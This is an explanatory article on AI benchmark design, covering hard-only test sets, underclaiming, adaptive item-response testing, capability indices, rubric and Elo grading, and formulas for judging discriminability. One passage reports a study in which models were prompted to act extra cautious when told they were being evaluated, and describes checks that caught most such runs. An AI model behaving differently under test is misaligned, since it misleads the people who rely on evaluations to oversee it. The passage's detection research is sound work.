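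Results for newer models are mixed. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that require careful inspection, such as a tangle of ropes in which one rope must be followed to its end. A program generated the 85 items from random shapes and an image model made them look realistic, so nobody chose them because a particular model had failed. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, despite its strong results on Humanity's Last Exam, scored 3.5%. When models could write and run their own image-analysis programs, they scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

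That is strong evidence that a model can do well on expert questions and fail at something people find easy. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to require repeated looking, which most requests don't require.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes a written question in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Some models recommended walking because it was so close, overlooking that the car has to be there. Of 12 models tested on 1,145 questions with an impossible plan or a missing requirement, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this kind of mistake 54.8% of the time. Eight avoided it less than 30% of the time.

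The researchers kept questions that a strong model failed and rewrote those where it noticed the problem, so their test is itself a hard-only test set. They say that it doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. The strict scoring also counted it as a failure when a model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the questions and missed the problem entirely on another 32.4%. When the researchers asked about the same facts without the distracting details, the models often knew them.

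Word puzzles give mixed evidence on whether the items people find easy are also easy for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words, including "data" and "papa", that more than 80% of people found and models missed more than 92% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on items that people found easier. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

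Current models still fail some items that most people find easy, especially those that require looking closely or contain misleading details. None of these studies measured how common such failures are in ordinary use. Some of these studies may already be out of date, since the best models now score high on Humanity's First Exam in a single try.

### Reading low scores as low ability

People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a low score on a hard-only test that a system can't do the task at all. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are. For example, one later paper cited models' low scores on Adversarial NLI as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the items were chosen. Bowman calls absolute scores on such test sets "meaningless as measures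 of model capabilities".

Old results cause the same problem. In 2017, researchers added misleading sentences to the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, and the F1 score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered questions, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analyzed the weaknesses of language models, and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

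Bowman argues that understating what a system can do backfires, even if it is meant to discourage careless use. An operator who sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who said it couldn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Understating capabilities also leaves governments and researchers less prepared for the effects of systems that work very well.

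Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. The suggestion covers only failures because developers usually keep a model's successes in the next generation and try to fix its failures. A low score therefore goes out of date faster than a high one.

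Conversely, a high average can hide failures, as A's 88.4% hides its 20% on hard requests. Bowman accepts that exaggerated claims of success are just as real and as harmful. Averages can also hide failures on requests that look nearly identical. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on instructions that set the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 followed 96.0% of them, but scored only 88.0% when it also had to follow close variants of an instruction to get credit. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

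*Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessments and ran each three times. Several were nearly perfect whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. A tester who ran each model only once could have ranked some of these among the best, and adding harder items would not necessarily have exposed the failures.

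## Graded evaluation that separates bad, mediocre, good and great

Graded evaluation tests systems on items of many difficulties, or scores their answers on many levels, to distinguish bad, mediocre, good and great systems. An item separates two systems best when its difficulty lies between their abilities, so a test for both weak and strong systems needs items at several levels of difficulty.

### Three blocks of 60 items

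The four systems in the earlier example, Bad, Mediocre, Good and Great, had abilities of −2, 0, 2 and 3. Suppose each takes 60 items at each of three difficulties, all with a discrimination of 1. The table gives the expected number of items each system would pass.

| Difficulty of block | Bad | Mediocre | Good | Great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 44 | 57 | 59 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 44 | 53 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 23 | 37 |
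| All 180 items | 20 | 65 | 124 | 149 |

Good and Great nearly tie on the easiest block, and Bad and Mediocre are only four passes apart on the hardest. Dividing each gap by its standard error shows how well each set of items separates neighboring systems:

| Items | Bad and Mediocre | Mediocre and Good | Good and Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at −1 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 at 1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
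| 60 at 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| All three blocks | 6.9 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 180 at 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| 180 at 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The easiest block contributes most to separating Bad from Mediocre, the middle block separates Mediocre from Good, and the hardest block separates Good from Great by about 2.8 standard errors. A gap of that size gives a test 80% power, the usual standard.

Spreading the items separates Good from Great less well than placing all 180 at 2.5, which put the two systems 4.8 standard errors apart instead of 3.6. A company that has already narrowed its choice to those two would do better with all the items at 2.5. The spread test is more useful for a public leaderboard, which receives systems of every quality.

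### Choosing the next item from the last answer

An adaptive test avoids much of this cost by giving each system its own items. It works in five steps:

1. The tester collects many models' results on a large pool of items and estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. The new system starts with an average ability estimate.
3. A program picks the unused item that carries the most information at the current estimate.
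4. The system answers, and the program updates the estimate.
5. The program returns to step 3 until it has used a set number of items or the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose the tester assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pool has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the system passes, its estimated ability rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of 0.40. Another pass raises the estimate to 0.74. If the system then fails a third item, with a difficulty of 0.74, the estimate falls to 0.45.

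If every item matched the system's ability exactly, the test would need about 61 items to measure Bad as precisely as the 180-item test does, and about 114 to measure Good. Shortening the test further depends on finding items with high discrimination. When a system has an even chance of passing, one item with a discrimination of 3 provides as much information as nine items with a discrimination of 1.

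Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried adaptive testing on six benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models over the course of training, using between 61 and 94 saved copies of each.

They compared adaptive testing with two simpler methods that use randomly chosen items, one scoring a model by its accuracy and the other by its estimated ability. They measured rank error by comparing a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same skill. They measured fluctuation by adding up the sizes of the score changes from one saved copy of the model to the next and dividing by the overall change, so a steady rise gives a value of about 1.

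| Measure and method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, random items scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank error, random items scored by ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, random items scored by accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Fluctuation, random items scored by ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
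| Fluctuation, adaptive items | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from scoring by ability. Choosing the items adaptively mainly makes the scores steadier. At 500 items, it still halves the fluctuation in scores but barely improves the ranking any more.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared their method with hard-only versions of two of the benchmarks. A hard version of MMLU with 1,848 questions gave an average rank error of 14.5 places, compared with 8.3 for the same number of adaptively chosen questions. The difference was much smaller for the 460 questions that SMART filtering left in ARC-Challenge, which gave an error of 15.9 places, compared with 14.0 for adaptively chosen questions.

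Adaptive selection also avoided most mislabeled questions. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets of the same size. Mislabeled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the program seldom picks them.

Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test as soon as the estimate was precise enough to distinguish neighboring models on a leaderboard. The number of items this took changed during training, with one model needing about 20 early on and more than 80 midway through. All the models were unfinished and had at most 65 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method ranks today's leading systems.

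### Ten items for a safety test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied adaptive testing to their eight safety tests. They estimated the items' properties from three-quarters of the models and tried the method on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the adaptive items ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full tests (a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94). This reduced the amount of testing by 97% to 99%.

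The advantage of adaptive selection over random selection shrank as the tests grew. At 25 items its errors were only 4% to 21% lower, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight tests. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful for frequent, rough checks, such as testing every new version of a model during development.

A spread of difficulties can also expose a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every request, and in others only one category of harm or requests containing a trigger phrase. They then checked whether each model's pattern of passes and failures was plausible for its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones looks suspicious even if its total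 score is ordinary.

With a cutoff that flagged 10% of normal models, the check caught at least 80% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious on only some requests. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most runs of this second kind, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. These models were only following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

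### Where the item estimates break down

Estimating an item's properties well takes many test-takers. School exams have thousands, but few distinct AI models have taken any one test. OpenEval, the archive described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses, but each of its datasets covers only 11 to 252 models.

In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that asking the same model a question again can reduce noise but doesn't add another test-taker. They suggest also using the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which carries more information than a pass or a failure. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only pass-or-fail results. But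 some companies don't reveal these probabilities, and there is no simple probability to use for a model that reasons before answering.

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. If every weaker model in a small group happens to fail an item and every stronger one passes, the item's estimated discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. The problem matters more for adaptive tests than for tests that choose items at random, because adaptive tests select the items with the highest estimated discrimination.

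Adaptive testing has another problem when a new model is better than all the models used to estimate how hard the items are. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the test quickly moves to the items every older model failed, but the older models' results don't show which of those items are harder, so the tester has to keep adding results from newer models.

The formulas also assume that one ability explains a system's results. On the safety tests, models that scored high on HarmBench tended to score low on OR-Bench-Hard (correlation of −0.67 or stronger), because refusing more requests raises the first score but lowers the second. Averaging the two scores would hide that trade-off.

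Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relaxed the assumption. They gave every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map, along with the usual ability and difficulty. The log-odds of model m passing item i are

$$\log\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i - \text{distance}(m, i)$$

A model is therefore more likely to pass items near it on the map than equally difficult items further away. Luo and colleagues fitted this to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", often ended up close together. On one logic task, a model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while another did the reverse.

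Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, had totals of 3,253 and 3,239, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from a tendency to do better on items with particular answers, and removed that part. Phi then fell from 396th place to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

These were extreme cases; the median model moved 61 places out of 1,348. The adjusted order isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the answers. The map is more useful for explaining why two models with similar scores differ than for replacing their scores.

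### Joining easy and hard tests on one scale

No single benchmark needs to cover every level of ability if some models are tested on more than one. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. Nobody has run either model on the other's test, but a third model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one.

If both tests have a slope of 1, each score converts to a distance between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. The third model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the tests are 3 units apart. The old model is at the easy test's difficulty, and the new model is 1 unit above the hard test's. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they never took the same test.

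The research group Epoch AI does this on a large scale with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a slope instead of an item's discrimination, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise with a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from published scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

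The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The last two rows of the table apply the curve to more capable models.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models at 145 and 150 by 24 points, while WeirdML separates them by only 10. For models at 169 and 174, almost no gap remains on ARC-AGI, but WeirdML still separates them by four points.

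A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of its position. If all the benchmarks were too hard, Epoch AI could not rate most models.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous high was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of the tasks models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

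Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch AI warns that adding new models or benchmarks may shift existing scores.

Like a score for a single ability, a single index can rank models in an order that doesn't hold for other abilities. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering (164 against 167). The index can also overrate models whose developers have tuned them for well-known benchmarks.

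The index also doesn't measure how good a model is in absolute terms. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Grading the answers as well as the items

A test can also separate systems by how good their answers are. Suppose two systems, Good and Great, attempt 60 hard projects, each with five independent checks. Good passes each check 30% of the time and Great 40%. Good's chance of passing all five checks on a project is 0.2% and Great's is 1%, so neither is likely to finish even one project. Counting finished projects puts the systems only 0.5 standard errors apart, while counting passed checks puts them 2.6 apart. The gain would be smaller if failing one check made the others harder to pass.

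A rubric gives partial credit to answers that have no single correct form. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) consists of 5,000 conversations about health, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. For a message about chest pain, a rubric might add 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 10 for explaining why, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A response that does all three would score 12 out of 20, or 60%.

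When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%, so the full set separated three generations of models. OpenAI also reported results on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that the leading models handled badly. The best score on this subset was 32%, kept well above zero by partial credit, and readers could compare it with the score on the full set.

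HealthBench also has a worst-of-k score, which takes the lowest score among k responses to each conversation and averages these across conversations. If a model's three responses to one conversation score 80%, 75% and 30%, its average is about 62% but its worst-of-3 is 30%.

Another method is to compare two systems' answers to the same task and record which is better. Many leaderboards turn such results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. In the usual formula, a system with rating $R_1$ beats one with rating $R_2$ with probability

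$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

Elo ratings use the same kind of curve as item response theory, with the opponent in place of the item. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings from 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,246 to 1,297, entirely above Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 1,204. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 67-point lead would be expected to win about 60% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,202, was effectively tied with Sonnet.

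Elo ratings have no maximum, so they can keep distinguishing systems as they improve, as long as the judges can see a difference. But they don't measure absolute quality, because a system can win every comparison with answers that are just less bad than its rivals'.

### What graders get wrong

Finer scoring depends more on the grader. HealthBench uses a language model to decide which criteria a response meets. Such graders can favor long answers, answers in a style like their own, or whichever of two answers comes first. A tester can detect a preference for the first answer by swapping the order and grading again.

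Random grading errors shrink the gaps between systems, as wrong answer keys usually do, but errors that favor one system can change the ranking. If the good system writes long answers, the great one writes short answers, and the grader adds points for length, the good system could score higher however large the test is.

It can be hard to tell a difference in ability from a difference in grading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three underlying abilities across the eight safety tests, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Language models graded all four tests of refusal strictness. A program that looks for particular strings of text graded both tests of contextual harm, and other kinds of automatic scorer graded the two tests of truthfulness. Some of the apparent difference between these abilities could therefore come from the graders.

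Graders can also fail to return a usable score. This happened with at least one response from 35 of the 169 models that had answered all eight tests, so the researchers left those models out of part of their analysis.

### Measuring whether a test can rank

Several researchers have proposed formulas for judging a test set, but some of them reward difficulty more than the ability to rank.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, introduced AdvScore to check whether a test set is still easier for people than for models. Each item's score is

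$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

Here μ is a skilled person's estimated chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The discount δ grows when human experts differ in their chances of success, which can mean the question is ambiguous. The bonus κ grows with the item's information, summed over all possible ability levels.

Sung and colleagues scored four test sets using answers from people and ten models. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older one, TrickMe, scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21 because the skilled models did better on them than the skilled people.

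A high AdvScore doesn't mean that a test can rank models. An item's information, summed over all abilities, equals its discrimination a, so κ is $1 - e^{-a}$ whatever the item's difficulty. An item that every skilled person passes and every model fails can score close to the maximum of 2, even though it can't separate any two of those models.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, measure the spread of the models' scores more directly. In AutoBencher, a language model proposes topics and writes questions, and a program looks for sets that are difficult, produce unexpected rankings and have high separability. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy:

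$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |v_m - \bar{v}|$$

where $v_m$ is the accuracy of model m and $\bar{v}$ is the mean for all M models. This number can be high even when some models tie. Four models that score 10%, 10%, 90% and 90% have a separability of 40 points, but the test doesn't separate the models within either pair. Separability also plays no part in AutoBencher's search for new topics, which uses only the accuracy of one model, because measuring the spread would mean running all the models on every candidate set.

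Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose three measures and tried them on 15 benchmarks with 11 models. Their discriminability score is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\,\sqrt{\text{share of model pairs more than 2 points apart}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and $\bar{s}$ is their mean. Dividing by the mean favors hard tests. Here are the results of both formulas for four possible 180-item tests of Bad, Mediocre, Good and Great, next to the smallest gap between any two neighboring systems:

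| Test | Smallest gap, in standard errors | Separability | Discriminability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over −1, 1 and 2.5 | 3.6 | 26.2 points | 0.57 |
| All at 2.5 | 3.1 | 22.8 points | 0.90 |
| All at 5 | 0.9 | 4.0 points | 0.99 |
| All at 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 points | 0 |

The discriminability score is highest for the test at difficulty 5, which barely separates Bad from Mediocre. Separability ranks the four tests sensibly here. But neither formula accounts for the number of items in a test, so a builder should also measure the gaps in standard errors.

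The same pattern appears in the real results. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a discriminability score of 0.74, with models scoring from 0% to 53%. ARC had only 0.11, although its scores ranged almost as widely, from 56% to 95%. AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, so two models that differ by one correct answer are more than two points apart.

Qian and colleagues' second measure is how closely a benchmark's ranking agrees with the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. AutoBencher instead treats disagreement with earlier benchmarks as a merit, since it may reveal something new. An unusual ranking could come from a neglected skill, a biased selection of items or noise, and neither formula can distinguish these causes.

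The third measure counts how often a larger model fails an item that a smaller one from the same family passes. Many such reversals can be a sign of wrong answer keys. Qian and colleagues used the three measures to select 35% of the items and still got nearly the same ranking (Kendall's τ of 0.93). But removing items on which smaller models beat larger ones builds the expected order into the test, so agreement with that order is no longer independent evidence that the test works.

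### A design with a separate hard block

A builder can benefit from hard items without basing the ranking on them. Suppose the graded test consists of the three blocks above, and a separate block contains 60 items of difficulty 5. The table includes a future system, Newcomer, with an ability of 5.

| System | Graded score, out of 180 | Hard block, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20 (11%) | 0 |
| Mediocre | 65 (36%) | 0 |
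| Good | 124 (69%) | 3 |
| Great | 149 (83%) | 7 |
| Newcomer | 174 (97%) | 30 |

The builder ranks the systems by the graded score. On the hard block, the scores of Good and Great are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, which is too close to rank them reliably, so the builder uses that block to measure how much room for improvement is left and to find failures to study.

Keeping the two scores separate also limits the effect of biased item selection. If people wrote the hard items to defeat Great, it might score 0 on them and fall behind Good there, but its 149 on the graded test would not change. The builder should choose the graded items without using the failures of any of the systems being compared, and have experts check the answer keys for both parts. If the hard tasks have steps that a grader can check reliably, partial credit would make the hard part more informative.

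The published results should include accuracy on each block, so that a company can weight the blocks by its own mix of requests. Running each item several times would also allow a worst-of-k score.

Newcomer scores close to the ceiling of the graded test but passes half of the hard block. The block's 60 items are now at the right level for ranking the best systems, so the builder can move them into the graded test and write a harder block to replace them. If the new edition keeps some items from every old block, their known difficulties link the two editions, so Newcomer's ability estimate remains comparable with Bad's.
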